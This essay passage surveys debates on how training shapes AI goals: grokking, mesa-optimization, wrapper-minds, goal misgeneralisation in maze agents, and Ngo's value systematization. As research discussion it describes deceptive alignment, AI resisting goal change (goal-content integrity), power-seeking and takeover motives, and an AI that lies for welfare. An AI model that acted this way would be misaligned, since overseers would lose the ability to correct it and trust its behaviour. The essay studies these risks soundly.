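Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to competition between a circuit that memorises and a circuit that generalises. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit. A higher logit for the right answer means a more confident prediction. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. The network learns the memorising circuit faster, but the generalising one is more efficient. Many training methods penalise large weights, so once both circuits fit the training data, further training makes the network rely more on the efficient one.

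Each additional sum gives the memorising circuit more to store, but the circuit that computes the rule doesn't need to grow. Varma and colleagues therefore expected a critical amount of data at which the two circuits are equally efficient. A network that has grokked should then go back to memorising if its training continues on less data than this. They observed this and called it *ungrokking*. They also found networks that improved late but only partly, which they called *semi-grokking*.

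Researchers have not agreed on why networks grok. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) lists several other explanations, including growth in the weights of a small part of the network and a difference between the solutions that training favours early and late. Some networks grok without an explicit penalty on large weights, often during cycles of instability late in training. The paper investigates whether the speeds at which a network memorises and generalises predict how large it must be to grok.

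Grokking is good evidence that ordinary training can replace stored answers with a rule. But clock arithmetic has an exact short rule, which most tasks lack, and ungrokking shows that whether training favours the rule depends on the data. Varma and colleagues also argue that training favours small weights, but a network with small weights does not necessarily take few bits to describe.

### Search as a compact policy

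*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) considers whether training could produce a network that pursues an objective of its own. The paper calls training the *base optimizer*, because it searches through possible parameter settings for ones that score well. The networks it produces usually don't search for anything. Training selects an image classifier for making few errors, for example, but the classifier doesn't need to consider errors when it labels a picture. But a network could learn to run its own search, comparing possible actions by some internal objective. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. Its internal objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

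Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, discuss how the task and the training method might affect whether this happens. They argue from compression that training on a varied task should tend to find search. Doing well at such a task takes a complicated policy, but base optimizers tend to favour simple learned algorithms. Search is a simple way to specify a complicated policy, because the network needs only an objective and a procedure for comparing actions, as the chess program needed only the rules and a way to look ahead.

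The forum post *my naive take on risks from learned optimization* quotes the prediction of "a highly compressed policy" and asks what experiment could prove it wrong. Grokking experiments test part of the second premise, but the clock arithmetic used in these experiments doesn't require search.

The third premise depends on the language used to describe the program. A search program is short because it repeats a loop. In a simple feed-forward network, data pass through each layer once, so a search of a hundred rounds needs a hundred copies of the loop, each with its own weights. So a search that is short in a programming language may be long in such a network. This objection matters less for networks that reuse the same weights, including language models that write out their reasoning and read it back.

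### When a generator becomes shorter

Suppose a system must act well in N environments, and 10 bits are enough to specify a plan for each. A table of plans takes 10N bits, while a generator that works out a plan from what the system observes takes 2,000 bits regardless of N.

At 200 environments, the table and the generator are equally long. At 150, the table is shorter, at 1,500 bits, so compression would favour storing the plans. At 1,000, the table takes 10,000 bits, five times as many as the generator.

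The generator can be useful even if it makes mistakes. If it gives the wrong plan in 50 of the 1,000 environments, specifying which 50 takes about 280 bits, and their correct plans take another 500. The total, including the generator, is still under 2,800 bits. The shortest description of a capable system may therefore be a general procedure plus a list of special cases.

In a new environment, the table has no entry, but the generator still produces a plan. The generator's short length doesn't guarantee that the plan is good, and we can't infer the generator's aim from its length. Suppose 1,950 of its bits specify how to observe, predict and search, and the other 50 specify what to search for. Those 50 bits might specify a final goal, such as making the owner rich, or where to find a goal, such as in the user's latest message. Both generators take 2,000 bits, but only the one with the owner's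 wealth built in has a substantive final goal.

### Does a generator need a final goal?

The blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, uses the name *wrapper-mind* for a system in which one fixed final goal controls how the system uses all its abilities. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, defends the view that training pushes systems in this direction. His argument goes roughly as follows:

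1. Training changes a system when it scores badly, so it moves towards systems that need less correction.
2. In simple environments, learned shortcuts are enough. A calculator can be perfect at arithmetic without pursuing anything.
3. If the environments are varied enough, the necessary shortcuts won't fit in the system's memory. The system must work out new ones as it goes, which takes a generator.
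4. In every environment, the generator's local goals must lead to what training rewards. A substitute for the rewarded aim would fail somewhere, and training would then correct it.
5. The generator must therefore start from a representation of the rewarded aim, or something close to it, that stays the same across environments.
6. In some environments resources are scarce, and any other goal would waste them. Training will therefore remove other goals and favour pursuing this one as strongly as possible.

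Ruthenis imagines an agent that has learned to win thousands of different games. It enters an unfamiliar shooting game, explores, builds a model of the rules and works out that it should eliminate the other team. If the agent had only played familiar games, its goal generator might be a compressed table. But if it also succeeds at new ones, he asks what the generator could contain other than a general idea of winning.

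He doesn't expect training to produce perfect wrapper-minds. The process may stop halfway, as he thinks it did with humans, and the final goal may be only similar to the rewarded one. He also denies that all intelligent beings converge on this structure. His claim is about systems produced by repeated small corrections towards a fixed standard.

Critics first objected to inferring an agent's internal structure from its training scores. An agent that wants something unrelated to the reward could still act as training requires because it understands that doing so will protect what it wants. It would then score the same as an agent that wanted the reward. More training examples might teach it more about what its developers reward without making it care about those things. Ruthenis replied that more varied training leaves fewer situations in which the two agents would behave differently. But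 the situations that remain may include the ones that matter most.

A system can also avoid correction without pursuing the rewarded aim. An agent learning a racing game might start driving in circles, stop encountering rewards and so stop changing. Another agent might have bad luck on the left branch of a fork and always go right afterwards, never discovering that the left branch was better. If an agent's own choices determine the experiences it learns from, giving it a varied world doesn't ensure varied training. One critic also thought the argument was nearly circular, because whenever training failed to produce the predicted agent, a defender could say the training had not been varied enough.

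The game example has a further weakness. Guns and two coloured teams might remind the agent of games that rewarded shooting the other team, and it could adopt that aim from familiarity without deriving it from a general wish to win. And if the unfamiliar game really rewarded standing still for thirty seconds, or burning all the guns in a pile, an agent with a general wish to win would have to discover that by trial and error, just as an agent without one would.

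Animals show how the two kinds of generator could lead to different behaviour. Hunger, fear and care for offspring have all helped animals pass on their genes. Suppose an animal understood that it could clone itself a thousand times. It would do so if its drives came from a single aim of spreading its genes, but it might take no interest if evolution had given it only the drives. Humans understand how genes spread, yet most don't organise their lives around spreading their own. This is evidence that a long selection process can produce very capable planners without making its criterion their final goal.

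In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis later described a more gradual process, in which an agent learns many shortcuts before it acquires a general ability to search for plans. Training makes only small improvements, so it wouldn't attach that search directly to the reward. Doing so would bypass the shortcuts, which contain knowledge the agent has not yet represented explicitly, and performance would drop. Instead, the shortcuts use the search for local purposes. Through the search, the agent gradually works out what each shortcut achieves and begins to pursue those aims deliberately.

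At that stage the agent is not a wrapper-mind, since it has many aims that depend on context. Ruthenis still expects it to combine them eventually, because conflicts among them waste effort and checking a long list before every action is slow. Combining them resembles value systematization, Ngo's idea that an agent comes to see its existing values as cases of simpler ones. The need for a generator alone doesn't imply that the agent will do this.

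### Goals that depend on the situation

In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, nostalgebraist questions the assumption that a very capable system would have one final goal that nothing inside it could ever change. The final goal contributes little to the system's skill. An AI that wants paperclips may play excellent chess, but wanting paperclips doesn't help it find a good move. The abilities to plan, prove theorems and understand people could serve many different aims, and nostalgebraist sees no reason why they would need a single fixed goal.

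Humans are the main example. They became far more capable than other apes without acquiring fixed final goals, and they often welcome changes in what they value. A person can reason that winning at chess would bring prize money, which would pay for a car, which they could drive to buy milk. This takes planning across several domains, but the person doesn't have to plan their whole life this way at once. The lack of a fixed goal matters greatly to nostalgebraist, because an AI system without one might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion.

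One reply to the post is that unstable goals will tend to become stable. In its example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice has reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. Or the two might agree on a compromise and permanently change themselves to pursue it, so that neither keeps undoing the other's work. The argument applies only to agents that can foresee and modify their future aims. It also depends on real conflict between those aims, and an agent that wants different things at work and at home may have little such conflict.

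Another reply describes values as a distribution over possible goals that depends on the situation and changes with experience. For example, a person's ordinary moral habits may not settle which charity to choose. The person might adopt a utilitarian principle for that question, then restrict or revise it where it conflicts with the old habits. This is a general procedure for extending values, and it doesn't require a single final goal. A system like this could still be dangerous because, as a further reply points out, even a mind whose aims keep shifting will usually find resources and influence useful.

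*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, makes a similar idea more specific. A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts, and rewards strengthen or weaken it. A child who often enjoyed sweets in the kitchen might develop a shard that makes sweets attractive when she is there. The shard could use her general ability to plan to work out how to reach a high shelf. On this view, many values can share one generator of plans.

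*Contra “Strong Coherence”*, DragonGod's case against a single fixed goal, draws on this account. Friendship and play evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce, yet people and other mammals seem to value them for their own sake. DragonGod also calls for experiments on which environments select for strong coherence. A commenter replied that people can place any mind inside a loop that scores its plans by a fixed goal, even if the method is inefficient at first. That reply shows only that somebody could build such a wrapper-mind, while the dispute over generators is about what ordinary training produces.

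### Three generators that match in training

Suppose a robot trains in 1,000 warehouses. In each one, a slip of paper tells it to fetch the medicine, and the medicine is in the only green box. The layouts differ so much that the robot can't memorise the routes, and it learns a generator that plans a route in any building. At least three generators would fit its training:

- The first has a standing goal of fetching medicine.
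- The second reads the slip and fetches whatever it names.
- The third heads for the most noticeable object, which in these warehouses is always the green box.

All three robots would get full marks in all 1,000 training warehouses. In the next warehouse, the slip says "batteries", the medicine is in a white box and there is a green rubbish bin in the corner. The robot with the standing goal fetches the medicine, the one that reads the slip fetches the batteries, and the one that follows the salient feature goes to the bin. Each follows a compact rule that generalises to the new setting. So we can't tell which rule a robot learned just from knowing that the rule is compact and that the robot succeeded in training.

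Ruthenis could fairly say that this training was not varied enough. If the developers also varied the slips and the boxes, the robots that always fetch medicine or look for green would fail, and training would correct them. But the remaining generator of the three takes its goal from the input, as the robot at the door did. Greater variety favours a substantive final goal only if the same final goal earns the reward everywhere.

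### Training one goal after another

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The best-known early example comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully and ran to the far right, often ignoring the coin. It had learned a general way to get through levels, but its training rewards had not distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end.

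Based on a similar experiment, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, Ruthenis expects that if the mazes and positions vary enough, the mouse will learn to seek cheese itself, even in a strange labyrinth with alien cheese. This is plausible for whatever features the developers vary, but it is unclear what the mouse would do about features they never thought to vary.

Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained image-reading networks of 4.8 million parameters to navigate 8 by 8 mazes, with a new maze in every episode. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step, and each episode lasted at most 200 steps. The goal was one of 12 possible objects, each a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue.

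They first trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of these 12 agents for another 3 million steps, each on one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all. They were interested in sequences because developers train language models in several stages, and narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour broadly.

For the tests, Brown and Young put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added green objects and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. The training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic.

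To check whether the choices fitted together, Brown and Young gave every object an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, then

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

An object with a 200-point lead should win about 76 percent of the time. If A leads B by 200 points and B leads C by 200, A should beat C about 91 percent of the time. No set of scores would fit cyclic preferences. The researchers fitted scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Across a larger set of almost 300 agents, including some trained with distracting objects, the scores identified the favoured object in 89.73 percent of held-out pairs, excluding near ties.

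The preferences are highly consistent, even without direct training for consistency. But a robot that likes crosses more than diamonds and red more than black would also pass the test. An agent's preferences can be orderly because it responds to features in a regular way, even if it has no final goal resembling the one its developers intended.

The agents did favour particular features. An agent trained only on a red cross favoured crosses much more than red objects. One trained only on a red diamond strongly favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds. The reward rule was the same in both cases, but crosses are more noticeable to these networks than diamonds. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest influence. Shape generally mattered more than colour, as earlier work on this type of network had found.

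Agents also kept their earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a stronger preference for red, and a much weaker one for crosses, than an agent trained only on the red cross.

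Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call *latent policy gradients*, which gives each feature a weight and predicts how training changes the weights. In a simplified version, suppose all features are equally noticeable, an object's value is the sum of the weights of its colour and shape, and training on an object raises its value to 1 by adding equally to both weights. All weights start at 0. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each. A red cross then already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Training on it adds the remaining 0.5, so red rises to 0.75 and cross to only 0.25.

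| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The agent that finishes with the red cross still gives diamonds a weight of 0.5, twice that of crosses. Reversing the order reverses this preference. The order would make no difference if the two goals had no feature in common. Brown and Young likewise found strong order effects only when the goals shared a feature.

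The full method also estimates how noticeable each feature is and how training on one feature affects others. The estimated strengths were about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. These estimates fit the behaviour of the agents trained on a red cross or a red diamond. The method uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents and ten weights for each agent's current values.

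Brown and Young compared their model's predictions with those of simpler versions, using a measure on which lower is better. The full model scored 0.151, and random guessing scored 0.368. A version using only the last stage of training scored 0.204, which shows that earlier training matters. A version that included both stages but ignored their order scored 0.153, so order accounts for little of the variation overall, though it can be decisive for a particular pair of goals. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted two-stage agents much better than chance. The full model was not perfect, since scores fitted directly to each agent's choices reached 0.092.

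Ten weights compactly summarize how an agent with millions of parameters chooses among hundreds of pairs. They describe a mixture of attractions that depends on the agent's training history, including some to things that no longer earn rewards. In this case, a compact generator of choices still included old aims.

The agents' training was not the kind Ruthenis has in mind. The maze changed every episode, so they had to learn a general way of navigating, but the goal object stayed the same throughout a stage, so they had no reason to distinguish "go to the red cross" from "go to crosses". Brown and Young also used only one kind of network, one training algorithm, at most two stages and one training run per sequence. Attractions to simple colours and shapes may add together more simply than the values of a system that understands contracts or friendships.

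They mention that much longer training might weaken the influence of noticeable features and early goals, and cite grokking as a reason. This might happen if the simplest efficient rule were the intended one. But in a maze where the only object to find is a red cross, an agent that seeks any cross gets the same reward as one that seeks only red crosses, however long training lasts.

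## Do goals become simpler as knowledge becomes more compressed?

Brown and Young's maze agents chose among a handful of colours and shapes. A more capable system would also learn physics, economics and psychology, and might restate its goals using the better concepts it gained. Richard Ngo sets out an argument that this would simplify the goals, until a very intelligent system wanted nothing more complicated than copies of some small pattern. He offers the argument as a reconstruction of Eliezer Yudkowsky's thinking, but doesn't endorse it himself or claim that Yudkowsky would.

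### The argument in three premises

In one thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Yudkowsky says he was thinking of an AI that acquires a goal nobody gave it, such as making tiny molecules that happen to be shaped like paperclips, though people often take the experiment as a warning about giving an AI the wrong instructions. He and Ngo now use the term *squiggle maximisers* for systems that try to fill the universe with some low-level pattern that means nothing to humans.

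Ngo's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. As systems become more intelligent, they compress their representations more.
2. The goals that are simplest to represent are decomposable and broad in scope.
3. So as systems become more intelligent, their goals will drift towards maximising some simple pattern.

Ngo defines intelligence roughly as the ability to find patterns in the world and use them, and patterns make compression possible. He leaves open how the compression happens. Scientists have found compact theories through debate, writing and dreams, and an AI might also find them in several ways.

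A goal is *decomposable* if we can score the parts of the world separately and add up the scores. Having as many gold coins as possible is decomposable because we can count the coins in each place and add up the totals, but we can't measure how just a society is by adding up the justice in each small region of space. A goal is *broad in scope* if it has no tight limits on where it applies. "As many squiggles as possible in this room" is narrower than "as many as possible anywhere", but it requires a definition of a room, including whether the cupboard and the doorway count. Ngo calls this part of the argument vague and speculative.

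Training may not correct a system whose goals have drifted because, as Ruthenis's critics pointed out, the system can behave as training requires just to protect its goals. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*, and a system with almost any far-reaching goal could do it. Training would then put no pressure on the system to keep a complicated goal, and methods that favour simple networks might gradually replace it with a simpler, perhaps very different one while the system's behaviour stayed the same.

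The argument allows a system to have more than one goal. When a commenter raised this, Ngo replied that the argument works equally well for many goals and concerns only why some of them would be goals to make squiggles. A system that wanted sixteen different patterns could satisfy all three premises and still have goals that conflict over how to divide up the universe.

Yudkowsky said that what matters is that the squiggles would be worthless even to someone with a very generous view of what has value, and that nothing important in his case depends on their being small or simple. He expects them to be small for a different reason. If each object scores one point, smaller objects leave room for more points. When Ngo asked for odds, he guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, and said this could be off by a factor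 of ten or even a hundred. He also said he wouldn't be shocked if their goals were far more complicated than human ones.

The premise about decomposable goals looks weak. One commenter pointed out that in networks that recognise images by applying the same small filters all over a picture, early layers respond to edges and patches, but later layers respond to whole dogs. A compact concept can therefore refer to something large. In *Value systematization*, Ngo himself accepts that even a superintelligence would have concepts at many scales, so "maximise power", or perhaps "maximise human flourishing", might be nearly as simple for it to represent as a molecular pattern. If so, a pressure towards simple goals doesn't favour worthless ones in particular.

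### How values might become more unified

The essay's main proposal is *value systematization*, which Ngo defines as the process in which an agent learns to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones. This process doesn't need squiggles. Ngo models it on the history of science, where physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behaviour as a result of traits that increased fitness.

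His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as everybody else, including that lying, cruelty and broken promises are wrong, but they come to care mainly about maximising welfare and treat the old rules as rough guides to it. Like a good physical theory, utilitarianism gives clear answers in cases where the earlier rules gave none, though most people find some of its answers repugnant. Less drastic examples include extending concern for one's family to a much wider circle, or turning a childhood wish to win games into one for large achievements.

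An AI that had learned to value curiosity, access to tools and stockpiles of resources might systematize these into the goal of gaining power over the world. One that valued human morality and cooperation with other AIs might arrive at benevolence towards all agents. So the process isn't necessarily harmful, but Ngo thinks it would be hard to predict or detect. He considers it the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire broad, unintended goals that would give it a reason to seize control.

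A commenter found this less plausible than the standard account, in which an AI seeks power only as a means to other goals. Human activists who want influence, for example, usually want it for the sake of a cause. Ngo replied that a system's final goals will probably be related to what training rewarded, and that training may well reward curiosity and gathering tools and resources. This explains how such things could become final goals, but it doesn't show that a system would merge them into one.

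The meaning of "simpler" is also unclear. Few people would call general relativity simpler than Newton's mechanics, but Ngo argues that it is simpler than Newton's mechanics plus a special adjustment for the orbit of Mercury, which Newton's laws got slightly wrong. A longer rule with no exceptions can have a shorter total description than a shorter rule with a long list of exceptions. But the saving in length depends on how many exceptions the agent has to deal with, so an agent that rarely meets a moral dilemma may save nothing by adopting a theory of ethics.

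Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls *value concretization*. Suppose an AI learns to value acquiring resources, and its developers then fine-tune it in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing only money now earns as much reward as valuing resources in general. If "money" is simpler to represent, it may replace the broader value. Similarly, someone who sets out to do good in general can end up caring mostly about one charity.

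The two processes can work together. If an AI has ten values that take 100 bits each and systematizes nine of them into a single value of 150 bits, the tenth value's share of the total rises from 10 to 40 percent. Further pressure towards simplicity might then remove that value.

Concretization might even make an AI safer. If an AI behaves well only to serve a hidden goal, and that goal rarely affects what it does, training might simplify its goals so that it values good behaviour directly. In Ngo's reconstruction of Yudkowsky's argument, a goal with so little influence on behaviour would instead drift towards squiggles. Simplicity alone doesn't determine which outcome to expect.

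### A shorter description of the same goal

One commenter on Ngo's argument imagines an AI that must choose a number from 1 to 10 and wants to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Once it learns the concept of an even number, its goal becomes "choose an even number". The description is shorter, but the AI wants the same thing as before. The commenter argues that better concepts let an agent describe the same goals in fewer bits, and that Ngo's argument doesn't show that the goals themselves become smaller.

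A list that records yes or no for each of the ten numbers takes 10 bits, while naming "even" takes roughly 4 if it is one of 16 concepts available to the AI. Suppose the original goal was to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 9. "Even" gives the wrong answer for 9 and 10. There are 45 possible pairs of exceptions, so specifying this one takes about 5.5 bits, which brings the total to 9.5, only slightly less than the list. An AI under strong pressure to be brief could save the 5.5 bits by dropping the exceptions. It would then choose 10 instead of 9, so its goal would have changed.

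The list and the concept can also agree on every old case but differ on new ones. If somebody adds the number 12, it fits the concept, but the list doesn't determine whether it belongs. Another commenter similarly noted that a compressor preserves the data it has already seen, but new data may continue it in several ways.

Ngo's main reply concerns *ontologies*, the sets of concepts agents use to represent the world. Someone who believed the earth was flat might have wanted to reach its edge. That goal is extremely complicated in modern terms, because to make sense of it we have to imagine a world with different laws of physics, where all the photographs from space are fake. Ngo thinks that whatever simplifies our concepts will also discourage us from constructing such a world just to keep the old goal. We would instead adapt the goal, perhaps to going into space, reaching the poles or extending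 the frontiers of exploration. Several old goals might become the same new one.

He thinks a milder version affects concepts that survive but become messy. Air, once thought to be a basic substance, is about 78 percent nitrogen, 21 percent oxygen and 0.93 percent argon. An agent with a goal about air would have to decide what to do when the proportions or the pressure were slightly different. The agent might find a goal about gases in general easier to adopt, until it learned that "gas" was also a messy concept.

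The commenter agreed that different goals might merge, but still expected the new goal to be very close to the old one when expressed in the old concepts. Both sides have good examples. Learning about even numbers leaves the goal intact, while learning that the earth is round ruins it. So how much a system's goals change will depend on how many of them refer to things that have no counterpart in its new concepts. People still wanted to drink water after learning that it is made of hydrogen and oxygen, but people whose deepest aims concerned witches or the favour of a god they stopped believing in had more to reconsider. Even then, the change comes from discovering a mistake, and two people who discover the same mistake may change their goals in different ways.

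### More concepts, more goals

A second commenter doubts that an intelligent mind's representations are simpler overall. A mathematician may have a more compact understanding of calculus than a student does, but also understands a great deal that the student can't represent. A mouse has no representation of calculus to compress. The same seems true of goals. A dog appears to want more complicated things than a single-celled organism does, a human wants more complicated things than a dog does, and a leading mathematician wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't state.

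For example, suppose an agent begins with ten goals that take 100 bits each. Better concepts halve the length of each goal but also let the agent form 30 new ones of 50 bits each. Together, its goals now take 2,000 bits instead of 1,000.

An agent that can draw finer distinctions can use them to form complicated goals as easily as simple ones. This counts against one possible reply to the even-numbers example, that better concepts make new and very simple goals available. The person who proposed the example considered this reply and added that growing wiser had repeatedly deepened their appreciation of how complicated their own values were.

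These comparisons show that the total size of the representations can grow even when each one is compressed, a possibility missing from the argument that compression leads to simple goals. But the comparisons aren't decisive, because the mathematician's hundred goals about theorems may all come from one love of mathematics, and humans differ from dogs in many ways besides intelligence.

### Systematic instead of short

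Ngo himself raises the related difficulty that very compressed knowledge is slow to use. In principle, the Standard Model of particle physics implies all of chemistry, but nobody uses it to work out how to bake bread. People and language models store huge numbers of facts that they could derive from other facts, because looking them up is quicker. Even a superintelligence would save time by doing this. So an intelligent agent may store less compressed representations alongside its compressed ones, which takes more space.

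He therefore replaces compression with *systematicity*, the extent to which an agent arranges its representations in a hierarchy where it could derive the lower ones from simple ones at the top. For example, a park ranger who knows many facts about a park's animals might learn the theory of evolution. The ranger keeps the facts, which are still useful every day, but the theory explains how they are related, introduces categories such as kin altruism, and helps predict how a newly arrived species will behave. If the facts take 20,000 bits and the theory takes 500, the ranger's knowledge has grown to 20,500 bits and become more systematic.

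Ngo compares a simple mind to a company with few employees and a systematic one to a company with few competing power blocs. The comparison helps explain why he thinks systematicity would be useful, but he says nobody can yet rigorously justify the claim that there is a general pressure towards it.

This change makes the premise about intelligence much more believable, but it weakens the connection with description length, since the total length can increase as systematicity increases. A hierarchy can also have several simple principles at the top. Euclid derived his geometry from five postulates, and a company with three power blocs may be highly organised without having a single purpose.

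### Are goals compressed like beliefs?

An agent with false beliefs makes bad predictions, which gives it a reason to improve its beliefs. Its goals aren't tested in this way, so an AI might have highly systematic beliefs and still want something complicated, such as for its users to live well in the ordinary human sense. Some people find this hopeful, because a capable AI will understand human concepts anyway, and it might be fairly easy to direct its goals towards them.

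Ngo answers partly by denying that goals and beliefs are distinct enough for a pressure on one to leave the other unaffected. He also thinks that systematic goals are useful for much the same reasons as systematic beliefs. An agent with many conflicting goals and no way to settle the conflicts will struggle to act coherently. If it pursues its goals energetically, it will also seek out unusual opportunities that its categories don't cover. It could decide each such case arbitrarily, but then its concepts would accumulate exceptions. Or it could look for principles that cover them all, which is systematization. Moral philosophers face the same choice when a thought experiment causes trouble for a theory, and they can either complicate the theory or accept an unpleasant conclusion.

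But one commenter pointed out that people often settle a conflict between values by going with whichever feels stronger at the time. Another compared moral judgement to skill at chess. Beginners learn that a rook is worth five pawns, but experts learn that a piece's value depends on the pawns and pieces around it, and their rules acquire more and more exceptions. A third commenter replied that chess players still have a single aim, to win. The rules of chess set that aim, and nobody has supplied an equivalent for a person's life.

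Some evidence also suggests that the urge to systematize values comes partly from education. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about acts that were disgusting but harmed nobody. University students readily explained their judgements, while working-class adults interviewed a few blocks away were often baffled that he wanted a reason. One story was about a man who did something obscene with a dead chicken, and 73 percent of the students were willing to tolerate the act. They were the only one of twelve groups in which a majority was. Ngo himself notes that people feel little urge to systematize their taste in food. A language model might learn to systematize values from what educated people have written, but then the habit would come from their culture rather than from compression.

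A value may also be more than a single representation that an agent could compress. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that human values are "diasystemic", meaning that each value is spread through the mind rather than contained in one concept, plan or piece of brain. Meeting an old friend may bring back warmth, but the feeling can fade without reviving the habits and ways of being together that made up the friendship. The essay allows that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate from the rest of its thinking. But in a mind like ours, improving the concept of friendship would change only part of what valuing a friend involves.

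### Conservatism and the protection of goals

Ngo finds another objection more convincing. An agent that cares about its present goals has a reason to stop them from changing. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that this holds for almost any goal, and Nick Bostrom later called it *goal-content integrity*. A system that wants to cure malaria can predict that less malaria will be cured if it stops wanting to, so it has a reason to resist even a new goal that is simpler or better in some other respect. Omohundro described an exception that resembles compression. If storing its goals took up a large share of an agent's resources, the agent might delete the parts it never expected to use.

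Ngo calls an agent's tendency to preserve its existing values *conservatism*. In his account, values have to balance simplicity against conservatism, much as beliefs have to balance simplicity against fitting the data. A squiggle maximiser would be an extreme case of favouring simplicity. Its goals would have started out close to its training tasks, and its earlier self would have found a universe of squiggles alien and undesirable. If it were even as conservative as a human, it would hesitate to let its values change so much.

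He expects early advanced systems to be more conservative than humans. Artificial networks can be much larger than brains and learn from much more data, so they have less need to save space. He suggests that, given a choice, these systems may even give up some intelligence to keep their current goals.

Ordinary training may also produce some conservatism, even if the system doesn't choose it. Gradient descent makes small adjustments, so a network's values will tend to change slowly. Later layers can be easier to change than earlier ones, which might protect values stored early in the network. Developers also dislike models that suddenly behave differently. But training methods favour simple solutions, as grokking illustrates, and developers may strengthen this tendency because it helps models generalise. Ngo would like to measure the pressures towards conservatism and simplicity in terms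 of the circuits that produce a network's outputs, but nobody has yet done so.

A small adjustment to a network can cause a large change in what it values. Suppose a system has learned to value honesty for its own sake, then comes to value it only because it usually increases welfare. Few of its internal workings need to change, and it may still tell the truth in nearly every case, but it will now lie whenever it expects a lie to do more good.

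Unifying values can make them less stable. Imagine an AI that runs a library and has two final values, preserving old books and giving people access to them. These conflict whenever a reader asks to borrow a fragile volume. The AI could resolve these conflicts by systematizing both values into one, spreading knowledge. Once it has scanned the whole collection, it no longer has a final reason to keep the originals, and it may pulp them to make room for computers. Its preferences are now more consistent, and it has the same final aim in every part of the library. But its goal persistence was low, because it lost the goal of preserving old books. If it had protected its original values perfectly, the conflict over fragile books would have remained.

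This complicates the usual picture of a dangerous AI as one that has unified values and resists changes to them. A system could start resisting change after its values had merged into one, since it would have no competing values and as much reason to protect that value as any other. But it could reach that point only by failing to protect its earlier values, and a later change of ontology might start the process again. The order of events matters to developers because they may test a system while its values are many and mostly acceptable, then release it before it has faced the decisions that would lead it to combine them. Ngo compares this to a politician who thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

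### Translated values

Thane Ruthenis once explained systematization much as Ngo did, but later preferred a simpler account. In this account, a mind models the world at several levels, such as individual people, social groups and countries. When an agent that cares about Alice and Bob starts planning at the level of countries, it translates its concern into terms that fit, such as improving the economy. Higher levels have fewer variables, so different values often translate into the same one. The agent stores the translation to save time.

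In Ruthenis's version, the agent keeps its original values. An agent that improved the economy for Alice and Bob's sake would still care only about them, although its policies might look benevolent toward everyone. He thinks humans sometimes forget which value came first, so a person who often reasons about millions of people may gradually come to care about welfare in general. A better-designed agent would not make this mistake. Concretization is the same process in the other direction, in which an agent turns a broad aim into something specific it can do today.

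Ngo agreed that this happens but denied that the lower level usually stays the same. Before Darwin, people's idea that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings was vague and mixed up with their religious beliefs. The theory of evolution changed what fitness meant. Similarly, a person with two moral rules may have no answer when they conflict, and a higher principle changes what the rules require as well as summarising them.

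Ruthenis and Ngo tried to settle the question with the example of a person who wants a particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute, and who then learns how the whole machine works. Ruthenis saw no reason for the person's goal to change, because what they already knew about the gear was correct. Ngo suggested that the person might come to care about whichever gear moves the piston, especially if the original gear kept replacing its own atoms and became hard to identify. Ruthenis answered that this person would have discovered what they had valued all along. Similarly, someone who learns that a friend's bank account has a different number sends the money to the new number without valuing anything new.

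By the end, Ngo and Ruthenis agreed on a good deal. Ngo accepted that a value won't change if it conflicts with nothing else and refers to something the agent already understands correctly. But he maintained that real agents' understanding is always incomplete, and that agents that want simple, well-defined preferences will systematize. Ruthenis accepted that such a desire exists but thought it too weak to explain much, in humans or in general. It would have to be strong enough to override the values it was simplifying, and it would need some limit, since the simplest set of values is an empty one.

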